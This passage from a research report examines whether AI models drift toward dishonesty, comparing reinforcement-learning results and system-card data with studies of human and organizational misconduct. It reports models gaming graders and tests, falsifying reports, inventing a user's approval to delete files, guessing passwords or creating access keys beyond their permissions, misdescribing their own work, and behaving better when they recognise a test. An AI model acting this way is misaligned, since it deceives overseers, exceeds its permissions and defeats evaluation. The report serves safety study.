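where p₁ and p₂ are the rates under the two beliefs. Here the gap is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In other words, believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 later. The late checkpoint was also the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. This is what one would expect of a model that has learned to please its grader.

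The rise from 40% to 87% overstates how much ordinary promise-breaking increased during training. Before any documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise well over 40% of the time, and both sets of documents made it more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The late checkpoint's original rate was close to 87%, so by default it behaved much as if the grader scored only the task.

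The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early checkpoint but a large effect on the late one. In a transcript the researchers picked as an example from the promise test, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership objected to broken commitments. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it stopped, and made the promise intending to break it.

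In tests of coding style, the researchers taught models that the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law had conflicting preferences on harmless matters, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the others, though the growth was weaker and less certain on some kinds of task. The balance among the other three changed much less. This is evidence against the explanation that the later checkpoint simply absorbed the documents better, since better absorption should also have widened the gaps among those three.

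All of this comes from one training run. Without a second run that used a more careful grader, the researchers cannot say whether flawed rewards caused the change or whether any long reinforcement learning run would have. Their work on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests gives somewhat better evidence about the cause. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. But the researchers compared these models with the originals, not with models trained for as long on tests they couldn't cheat.

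### Successive Claude models

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with each major model. The 2026 cards mostly record improvements in honesty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, compares how often successive models cheated or lied during their own reinforcement learning. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the April card for Mythos Preview, reports how often a model made up results when it lacked the tool a task needed. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog and so a weaker source, summarises the June card's test of whether models admit that a coding session went badly.

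| Behaviour | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summary of a failed coding session | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Opus 4.8: 3.7%; Fable 5: 4.6%; Mythos 5: 6.0% |
| Inventing input or results when a tool is missing | Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Mythos Preview: 15.2% |
| False report of its own work during training | Opus 4.6: 0.59%; Sonnet 4.6: 0.46% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |
| Rewarded cheating on programming tasks during training | Opus 4.6 to Fable 5: 0.12–0.44% | Mythos 5.1: 0.06% |

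The last two rows use tasks that the models shared, but the rest of their training differed, which limits the comparison. Anthropic designed the measure of false reports to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Attempts to cheat were far more common than rewarded cheating and occurred in roughly 20–28% of episodes on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models.

The trend within a run matters more for the drift hypothesis than the trend between releases. Anthropic sampled episodes at every step of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning and found that cheating that the grader rewarded stayed roughly stable. This is evidence against a steady increase during that run, but it does not cover milder faults such as slanted framing.

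In the same run, some tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen began at a login page, but the prompt gave no password. The scoring favoured answers that guessed common passwords or, in extreme cases, created new access keys. Anthropic then built a test from tasks whose training versions did not have this flaw. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess a password in every trial and made more serious attempts to get around the system in about 20% of them. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour had generalised. But all its earlier production models that took the test also guessed in every trial, so the result doesn't show how much this run contributed. An audit found that about half of the computer-use tasks rewarded hacking or left openings for it, and Anthropic removed them from later runs until it could improve them.

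Honesty improved on some measures but not others. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished tasks less often than previous models. But it was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed system prompt instructions to make a false statement when it judged the harm to be low. According to Digital Applied, Mythos 5 was more likely to present a real bug as a "design decision" than to report it, which a test that counts only false statements could miss.

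More serious falsehoods also survived, though very rarely. While monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's approval to delete some files or jobs and made up a quotation of the user giving it. Cases of this general kind made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

Some of the progress appears only when models are told not to cheat. On programming problems with no honest solution, Opus 4.6 cheated 45% of the time, or 37.5% when told not to. All Things How reports rates of 45% and 12.5% for its successor, Opus 4.7, which therefore followed the instruction more often but cheated just as often without it. For Mythos Preview, the rates were 37.5% and 20%, according to *Section 4a*, another part of the notes on its system card. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests a test of only about 40 attempts, so the smaller differences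 may be due to chance.

Later releases continued the general improvement. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and made things up less often. In September, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated situations. Other companies' models have not all improved. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

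### Models that recognise a test

A model whose honesty depends on the grader may also do well on an honesty test because it recognises the test. In early November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an experiment with a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when told in a line at the top of the prompt that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%.

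Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor, so some of the improvement may be real. But the experiment used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 had an average cheating rate of about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. In some of the remaining cases, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions falsely. The descriptions gave slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did. These cases had at first looked like mistakes by the grader because the descriptions seemed innocent.

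Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to determine how much it thinks about being graded. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 mentioned a possible grader in most long programming episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and that the rate hardly rose afterwards. But according to the o3 study, Anthropic's earlier probes of Fable 5's internal activity showed that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

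In Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed internal signs that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, a better audit score could mean that a model has become more honest or that it has become better at recognising tests.

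## Escalating dishonesty in individuals

The drift hypothesis resembles an older idea about people, that small lies lead to larger ones. Fraudsters often explain themselves this way. *The slippery slope of dishonesty* (Engelmann and Fehr, 2016) quotes Bernard Madoff, who ran a vast investment fraud, as saying that it starts with a few hundred or a few thousand and then snowballs. But a fraudster has good reason to describe his crimes as a gradual slide, so psychologists have tried to produce one in the laboratory, with conflicting results.

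### Advice about a jar of coins

*The brain adapts to dishonesty* (Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment. Participants saw photographs of jars holding £15 to £35 in pennies and advised a partner on how much each jar contained. The partner, an actor, supposedly had a worse view and submitted the final estimate for both of them. Participants believed the partner expected them both to be paid for accurate estimates. But the payment rule changed between blocks of 60 trials, and only the participant knew this.

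In one block, both players earned money for accuracy, so the researchers got an honest estimate of every jar from each participant. They subtracted this estimate from the participant's advice about the same jar in the other blocks and treated the difference as the size of the lie. The table shows the results for 55 people.

| Who gained from an overestimate | Average lie | Change over the block |
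|---|---|---|
| The participant, at the partner's expense | £7.11 | Grew (p = 0.001) |
| Both | £12.84 | Grew (p = 0.03) |
| The partner, at the participant's expense | −£0.16 | None (p = 0.79) |

Participants hardly lied in the condition in the last row, so there was little lying that could grow. A second experiment with 25 people therefore compared lies that benefited only the participant with lies that benefited only the partner. Neither kind reduced anyone's pay. Both kinds began at a similar size, but only the self-serving lies grew. In half of these blocks the profitable lie was an underestimate, so participants weren't just naming larger sums over time.

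Participants couldn't have been learning that bigger lies paid better, because they received no feedback and knew that only one randomly chosen trial would count. When asked about their strategy, nobody in the first experiment described a plan to increase their overestimates gradually.

Engelmann and Fehr call the increase "small but gradual". Across the 60 trials, the correlation between trial number and the average lie was 0.66 when the partner lost and 0.83 when both gained. Growth was less regular for any one person than these correlations suggest, because averaging 55 people on each trial removes most of the individual variation.

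Some participants may also have doubted that the partner was real, in which case they were not deceiving anyone. At the end of the second experiment, the researchers revealed that the partner was an actor and asked participants whether they had suspected this. Ten of 35 said yes, and the researchers excluded them. The researchers had not asked so directly in the first experiment, so some doubters probably remained in that sample.

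### A weaker response to each lie

Twenty-five participants in the first experiment did the task in a brain scanner. Garrett and colleagues looked at regions that earlier studies had linked to emotion, chiefly the amygdala. When lying benefited the participant at the partner's expense, a lie of a given size produced a weaker signal in these regions late in the block than early on. This is consistent with emotional adaptation, in which lying feels bad at first but the feeling fades with repetition and does less to deter further lies.

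The researchers then tested whether a fall in the signal came before a bigger lie. If B is the signal on a trial and d is the size of the lie, then for three trials in a row they compared

- the fall in signal per pound, (B₁ ÷ d₁) − (B₂ ÷ d₂), with
- the growth of the next lie, d₃ − d₂.

Larger falls predicted larger increases (p = 0.021), but only when the lies were self-serving. However, d₂ appears in both expressions, so chance variation in a single lie can create or hide a correlation between them. When the researchers paired each person's brain data with another person's behaviour, the link usually disappeared. That suggests the link was specific to the individual, but it does not clearly remove the arithmetical problem.

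The evidence for the emotional interpretation is also indirect, because the amygdala responds to many things. Engelmann and Fehr recommend measuring bodily arousal and asking participants how they feel. To support the emotional interpretation, Garrett and colleagues cite an older experiment in which students who took a drug that dampens arousal were twice as likely to cheat on an exam as students who took a placebo. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone said the brain result needed replication in a larger sample.

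Duke University's record of the jar study paper shows no retraction. Dan Ariely, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty pledges that its journal retracted in 2021 after other researchers found fabricated data in one of the experiments. Ariely has denied fabricating the data. According to the jar study paper, Garrett collected that study's data and analysed them with the senior author, Tali Sharot.

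### When lying stays level or falls

Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found no growth in dishonesty in three preregistered experiments. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, and higher numbers earned more. Honest reports would average 3.5. In the first experiment, reports averaged 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so lying, if anything, fell. However, participants also had to memorise strings of letters during the task, which Reis and colleagues acknowledge may have counteracted an increase. Die rolls also vary a lot by chance, so the experiments could have missed a small increase.

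In 2015 Daniel Effron and colleagues gave people 20 chances to cheat and found little change until the last round, when cheating jumped. They suggested that people cheated more then to avoid regretting a missed opportunity. In *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (2025), Wu, Sun and colleagues noticed that Effron's participants expected to keep their earnings from every round, whereas Garrett's expected to be paid for only one. They tested both payment rules using a computerised die and secretly recorded the true results, so they could identify individual lies.

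| Experiment | People | Rounds that counted for pay | Lying over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues, first experiment | 55 | One at random | Rose |
| Wu and colleagues, first study | 38 | One at random | Rose |
| Wu and colleagues, first study | 38 | All | Rose, then fell |
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | 40 | All | Fell slightly (p = 0.052) |
| Reis and colleagues, second experiment | 46 | Each rule in turn | No significant change |
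| Reis and colleagues, third experiment | 66 | One at random | No significant change |

The payment rule can't be the whole explanation, because Reis and colleagues used both rules and found growth under neither.

Wu and colleagues explain the fall by moral balance theory, which holds that people tolerate a moderate amount of wrongdoing in themselves and behave better once they reach that limit. Guilt could have this effect by leading people to make up for earlier lies with later honesty. But these studies did not measure guilt, and two further ones suggest a simpler explanation, that people who have earned enough may have less reason to lie. In the last study, with 128 students, Wu and colleagues guaranteed some participants 60% of the pay they had called ideal, and others only 10%. The better-paid students lied about once in 20 rounds on average, compared with nearly four times for the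 others. Linear fits show lying rising from about 13% to 28% of reports in the low-pay group and falling from about 8% to 3% in the high-pay group.

The evidence that satisfaction with pay changes the trend is weaker than the evidence that it reduces lying overall. In a similar study with 130 students, one of the two main analyses found no significant difference between the groups' trends (p = 0.49). Wu and colleagues recruited only students who said they had come mainly for the money, so other people might respond less strongly to pay.

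*Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions* (Reeck and Ariely, 2025) provides some evidence that some cheaters want to stop. Participants saw dots on a screen for a second and said which side of a line had more. Choosing one side paid ten times as much as choosing the other, whether or not the answer was right. After one round, 78 students could choose equal pay for both sides in the next, which removed the temptation but halved what a constant cheater could earn. Five of the 15 worst cheaters chose equal pay, as did 68% of the fairly honest students. Those who switched no longer favoured the side that had paid more. The choice may reflect guilt, but some students may have wanted an easier task, and the five heavy cheaters who switched are a very small group.

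### Gradual and abrupt temptation

In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments to test whether people cheat more when the rewards or opportunities for cheating increase step by step than when they appear suddenly. The third experiment used a version of the dots task with 92 people. Over 50 rounds, one group saw more and more trials on which the better-paid answer was wrong, while the other group saw such trials only in the last five rounds. Although those five rounds offered both groups the same temptation, the first group cheated more.

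Reeck and Ariely reanalysed the data and found that 12 people in the gradual group (26.1%) cheated on all five of the final trials, compared with 3 in the abrupt group (6.5%). The fourth experiment, with 207 people, showed the same pattern. The gradual group had also had many more chances to discover that cheating paid and that nobody objected, so this experience may explain part of the difference in the dots task.

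Welsh and colleagues propose a different mechanism, moral disengagement. This is the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people persuade themselves that their own standards do not apply to what they are doing. A small misdeed is easy to excuse, and the excuse then makes a slightly larger one seem acceptable. Just before the last five rounds, participants rated their agreement with four such excuses, for example that nobody should be held responsible for a wrong answer when the dots vanish so quickly. Gradual temptation led people to agree more with the excuses, and agreement predicted cheating.

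In the reanalysis, the estimated effect through these excuses was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval (0.02 to 1.22) that barely excluded zero. The excuses may also have followed the cheating instead of causing it, because everyone whom Reeck and Ariely classed as a constant cheater had settled on the better-paid side before answering the questionnaire. In another test, Welsh's team asked participants to think about risks and bad outcomes just before a chance to cheat. According to Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, this prevented cheating.

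*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2017) reports the opposite pattern in four experiments on bribery. Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes the first, in which 86 students played an auction game and could bribe a public official. In the gradual version, players could invite the official to a banquet to gain an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds, and then on a holiday to gain it in all of them. In the abrupt version, they could gain the full advantage with one severe bribe. The total cost was the same, but more players committed severe bribery when they could do it in a single step.

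Part of the disagreement may come from how the experiments count. A player who takes the gradual route has to agree to bribery twice, so

P(severe bribery) = P(first bribe) × P(second bribe, given the first).

Suppose that 50% of players would choose the single severe bribe, while 60% would pay for the banquet and 70% of those would go on to the holiday. Players who had already bribed the official would then be more likely to commit severe bribery (70%) than players offered it at once (50%), as the slippery slope predicts, though the banquet may also have filtered out the most honest players. But only 42% of those offered the gradual route would complete it, so the abrupt route would still produce more severe bribery. In the dots task, by contrast, people who resist the early temptations can still cheat in the last five rounds.

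The kind of misconduct matters too. Someone in the dots task picks the wrong side dozens of times and can pass each choice off as a mistake, so their discomfort has time to fade. A bribe can't be passed off as a mistake, and the game offered only a few chances to pay one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to repeat corrupt acts in quick succession, but may seize a single exceptional opportunity. On this reading, dishonesty is more likely to grow gradually when the acts are small, deniable and often repeated, and to jump suddenly when they are rare and obvious. An experiment that varied both deniability and the number of steps within one task could test this.

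### Fading discomfort, excuses and self-image

Emotional adaptation and moral disengagement both predict escalation, but they differ on whether people's view of cheating changes. People should still think cheating is wrong if only their discomfort has faded, but should condemn it less if they have justified their cheating to themselves.

Reeck and Ariely's evidence favours fading discomfort. In an experiment with 79 people, 22 ended up cheating constantly. These 22 rated their own behaviour as less ethical than the others rated theirs, and when the researchers described constant cheating to them, they condemned it as much as the others did. They also expected to feel less ashamed than the others did about taking a ream of paper from work, although they judged the theft about as harshly. It isn't clear whether cheating had reduced their sense of shame or they had less to begin with.

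The claim that these people changed during the task is also uncertain. Reeck and Ariely counted someone as having switched to continuous cheating if they chose the better-paid answer in every one of the last 10% of tempting trials. In their first experiment, 19 of 36 students did so. But that was only about five trials, and someone who cheated at a steady rate of 80% would cheat on all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). In later experiments, some of the people counted as switching had chosen the better-paid side from the first trial. Those counted as switching answered faster once they were cheating constantly, which Reeck and Ariely take as a sign that they had stopped deliberating, but practice also makes people faster.

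The wish to keep an honest self-image, by contrast, limits dishonesty. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008 that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Engelmann and Fehr note that participants in cheating experiments typically take only about 20% of what they could, even when detection is unlikely. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* reports that in one set of die-rolling studies, only around 2.5% of people lied to the maximum. The self-image theory alone predicts that lying will level off. For it to escalate, something else must raise the limit, such as an excuse or a failure to notice how much one has already lied.

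One of the best-known results supporting the theory has failed to replicate. In the original experiment, people who tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved fewer puzzles than people who recalled books they had read. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that 19 repetitions with 4,674 people found no such benefit. Those given the moral reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. This is stronger evidence against moral reminders as a remedy than against the observation that most people cheat only a little.

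Reminding people of their own conduct may work better. Reeck and Ariely showed half of their 79 participants a running total of their earnings, and the other half a running count of how often they had chosen each side. Of those who saw their earnings, 45% cheated constantly, compared with 10% of those who saw their choices. This fits the self-image theory, since it is harder to think of oneself as honest with a lopsided count on the screen. The count may also have made participants worry that someone else would notice.

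People can use a grievance as an excuse to cheat. Reeck and Ariely reanalysed data from an earlier experiment in which 89 people played a rigged slot machine before each of four rounds of the dots task. The share of people who constantly cheated rose from 38% in the first round to 66% in the fourth among those who always lost money, but only from 19% to 26% among those who always won. The losers may have felt entitled to compensation, or they may just have wanted the money more.

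These experiments all tested people who acted alone, without colleagues who might come to tolerate their misconduct, and most repeated one kind of act within a single session. They therefore provide much better evidence about lies becoming larger or more frequent than about lies spreading to other situations. The jar experiment suggests that dishonesty can stay limited to situations that reward it. Reeck and Ariely found that 52% of the 25 people in the scanner lied on every final trial when lying earned them money at their partner's expense, but only 8% of them did when lying cost them money.

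## Normalization of deviance in organizations and groups of AI agents

Unlike the lone participants in laboratory experiments, people in organizations have colleagues, written rules and precedents, and small departures from the rules can build up over years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own rules. She developed the idea to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger.

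### The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets had failed, and hot gas escaped. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned that cold weather might affect the O-rings, but managers went ahead with it. A presidential commission blamed flawed decision-making. Its report suggested that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly taken a risk and broken NASA's rules.

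In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she also expected to find misconduct. But when she checked the three most controversial apparent violations of NASA's procedures, she found that all three actions complied. For example, a manager had repeatedly waived a "launch constraint" on the boosters, which commission members took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review.

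She then worked through the booster decisions from 1977 to 1985 in order, and found a sequence that repeated from launch to launch:

1. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design had not predicted.
2. NASA officially acknowledged a possible danger.
3. Engineers analysed the damage.
4. Engineers and managers officially reclassified it as an acceptable risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

When engineers first accepted such damage, they set a numerical standard for how much was tolerable, and the shuttle's safe return made that standard a precedent. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted, not with the original design. Suppose a group accepts damage up to 20% worse than the last case it accepted. After ten such steps, it could be accepting damage about six times as bad as the first case, even though no single decision looks reckless.

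The danger was also hard to see at the time. Several undamaged flights often followed a damaged one, which suggested that a fix had worked. In January 1985, after a launch in severe cold, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one O-ring and reached its backup, but such cold seemed unlikely to recur. Once damage became frequent, it looked routine. Senior reviewers knew even less, because the thick files and day-long arguments at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though everyone knew about the damage. Budget cuts and a demanding schedule also made compromises between cost and safety a normal part of the job.

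Vaughan argues that the final decision followed the same pattern, with the cold as the new anomaly. The participants argued fiercely but followed NASA's norms for such decisions, and she concludes that this conformity caused the disaster. Before that decision, even Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who objected most strongly to the launch, had agreed that the boosters were an acceptable risk. If she is right, NASA's staff were mistaken but not dishonest in what they had told each other about the O-rings.

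### Columbia and the critics

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing. Foam had struck shuttles for years, and engineers had repeatedly judged the damage tolerable. Vaughan's *System Effects* reports that days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used Vaughan's research to compare the Columbia and Challenger accidents, and concluded that NASA had not fixed the organizational causes of the Challenger accident. After Challenger, NASA had moved or retired the managers responsible, changed its rules and begun to track anomalies, but its safety offices still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Vaughan worked on the board's staff and, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*,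 largely wrote the relevant chapter of its report, so the board's agreement does not independently confirm her theory.

Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan's reading of Challenger reduces people to cogs and makes the disaster seem inevitable. Boisjoly complained after reading her draft, "You make us sound like puppets." Her argument also has a gap, since someone can follow every procedure and still push through a launch he believes is dangerous. Vaughan's best answer is that the engineers who opposed the launch had written the earlier analyses that accepted the damage. She also found that the commission had heard lopsided evidence, because it called only the seven working engineers who had opposed launching, out of fifteen who took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch.

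### How corruption becomes routine

In 2003 Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed a model of how groups come to accept conduct that outsiders would plainly call corrupt. University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual* explains it with the case of a national pharmacy company. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, wrongly rejected about 10% of the company's claims. Instead of disputing the rejections, an official had staff submit every tenth claim twice. Three processes can make such a practice last:

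- Institutionalization builds the act into routine work. The clerk who entered the duplicates didn't know why, and the practice continued long after the official had left.
- Rationalization provides an excuse that the group accepts. In this case, the company was only taking what Medicare owed it.
- Socialization teaches newcomers to go along. Colleagues treat their doubts as naive and praise corrupt acts as "loyal" or "aggressive".

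The pharmacy had an unusually good excuse for submitting duplicate claims. Medicare paid only 90 of every 100 genuine claims. If the pharmacy added ten duplicates and Medicare rejected one of them, the pharmacy was paid for 99 claims, still fewer than the 100 genuine ones. Rationalization in organizations resembles moral disengagement in individuals, except that colleagues supply the excuse and repeat it.

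Ashforth and Anand argue that lasting corruption requires all three processes. Without socialization, for instance, it would die out as the people who started it left. But the fraud in their example persisted without growing, since the instruction years later was still to duplicate every tenth claim.

### Misreporting that starts small

Company accounts provide better evidence of growth. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, studied 49 companies that the US financial regulator, the SEC, had accused of misstating their earnings. They classed as fraud the 13 cases in which the SEC said the main motive was personal gain and made at least one executive give up the proceeds. They classed the other 36, in which executives mostly wanted to meet a budget or forecast, as misreporting.

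The misreporting cases may have begun with optimism. Suppose a company earns 100 a year but reports 110 by counting 10 of next year's earnings early. The second year then starts 10 short, so reporting 110 again requires borrowing 20 from the third year, which in turn has to borrow 30. The manager has to borrow more each year to report the same figure, even if they become no more tolerant of lying.

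The data fit this account. The median misstatement grew by 18% between the first and second years and by another 26% between the second and third, although many cases ended before a third year. The researchers matched each company with one of similar size and industry that the SEC had not accused. In the first year of misstatement, true earnings fell by a median of 38% in the misreporting companies and 31% in the others, so bad luck alone doesn't explain the misreporting. Evidence that the accused executives were more overconfident was mixed. They had less performance-related pay, which some theories link to mild overconfidence, but they did not generally differ in education or gender.

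In the 13 fraud cases, the misstatements began in a very bad year and continued after business had improved, rather than growing steadily. The cases that look most like a slippery slope are therefore those that may have started without any intention to deceive.

However, all 49 companies had been caught. A manager whose optimism proved justified could have made up the difference and never appeared in the data, and a growing misstatement is probably easier to detect than a shrinking one. The matched companies don't solve this problem, because nobody knows how many of them had made a similar small overstatement.

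The Challenger case has the same limitation. Vaughan found the phrase "acceptable risk" in NASA's charts for other shuttle components too, and over 700 parts had the same official rating for the consequences of failure as the boosters. Almost none of those parts ever destroyed a shuttle. Case studies chosen for their bad outcome can show how small departures grew into a disaster, but not how often they do. If 1,000 organizations tolerate small departures and ten of them end in disaster, a study of those ten will show earlier tolerance in every case, even though the risk was only 1%.

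Jenkins and Delbridge (2017) avoided this problem by accident in *Trusted to Deceive*, a study of lying at work. They set out to study working conditions at a British call centre and discovered that its receptionists routinely pretended to be in their clients' offices. New staff felt uncomfortable at first, but many came to enjoy the pretence and take pride in doing it well. The company broke no law, had grown from four employees to 97, and had won business awards. Lying had been its strategy from the start, so the case shows how newcomers learn to accept dishonesty but not how an honest organization becomes dishonest.

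### Cheating among AI agents

Researchers can rerun a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision) with different precedents, which they can't do with NASA's history. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 preregistered experiments in November with about 20,000 agents. Each agent was one session of a model, counted again in each round, and about 80% of them used gpt-5.6-luna.

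The agents received programming problems, each with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which usually marked each program as accepted or rejected. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from several experiments.

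| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

In teams that began with an empty record, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Comparing the agents that saw a cheat with those working alone, of which 7% cheated, overstates the effect of the example, because the sentence about acceptance also encouraged cheating. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

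A teammate's cheat could influence other agents by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it. The effect of the audit note supports the first explanation, since the code was identical. But most agents also copied a cheat that the record only marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing a working method was often enough. The 34% in the last row is harder to interpret, because in other experiments about a third or more of the agents cheated without seeing a cheat.

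Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow the group. It reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy cheats.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Cheating reached 30% within a few rounds when planted honest agents stayed silent, but only 12% when they posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

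Copying may not explain all of that difference. Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random, and a problem that encourages cheating could produce more cheaters throughout a network. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had not seen any cheating.

The cheating spread through the text that agents read, without any training of the models. The text's influence mostly disappeared when it was removed. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

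The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which fraudulent mathematical proofs spread through a shared library that automatically stored every accepted proof. The fraudulent proofs could have a lasting effect if developers trained a new model on such a library, but Vaid's experiments did not test this.

### Counterparts in training

NASA's shifting baseline has a close counterpart in training. If developers train in several rounds and measure the KL penalty each time from the latest model, the baseline moves with the policy. With the same judge throughout, the formula for the best policy gives each answer after n rounds the weight

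π₀(y | x) × exp(n × r(x, y) ÷ β).

This is the same as one round with a penalty n times weaker. In the worked example with the judge that overrates fabrication, one round at β = 1 lowers the share of honest answers from 90% to 84%. Four rounds lower it to 50% and ten to 2%, the same as single rounds at β = 0.25 and β = 0.1. Yet none of the ten rounds lowers the share by more than about 14 percentage points, so a developer who compared each model only with the previous one might accept every step. Comparing each model with the original would reveal the decline.

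The judge's standard can shift too. Raters who mostly see overconfident answers may start to consider them normal, and a reward model retrained on their choices would learn the new standard.

An exploit that the judge misses is like a damaged joint on a shuttle that lands safely, because the result counts as a success and nobody investigates. At NASA, repeated success kept strengthening the belief that the joints were safe, but under GRPO a model learns almost nothing more from a problem once all its answers exploit the judge equally well.

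Correction may work better on models than on people in organizations. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that threats of punishment are ineffective where deviance has come to seem normal. People who think they are following the rules have no reason to feel threatened. A penalty in training doesn't require the model to recognize a fault. If the judge detects the exploit and scores it low enough, the update makes the exploit less likely.

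Other parts of the organizational account have no clear counterpart in AI training. During an ordinary training run, a model has no career to protect and no colleagues to reassure it. The nearest thing to socialization is training a new model on an older model's accepted outputs. A model that answers separate questions also doesn't have to cover up its last false answer, as a manager must cover up last year's misstatement. A model working on a long task might have to, for example by inventing test results to support its earlier claim that a program worked.

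Vaughan's account may apply more directly to developers than to their models, because developers have schedules and precedents and rely on summaries of test results. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' doubts. Normalization would require a company to repeatedly release models despite such warnings and lower its standard each time, so this single release doesn't show it.

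Rationalization may have opposite effects in organizations and in training. In a company, a good excuse helps a corrupt practice survive, and Vaid's agents also copied a cheat more often when it seemed permitted. But in Betley's original experiment, training a model on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when users in the training data had requested the code for a legitimate purpose. Permission may therefore make a particular exploit more common but less likely to affect the rest of a model's behaviour.

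## Inoculation prompting

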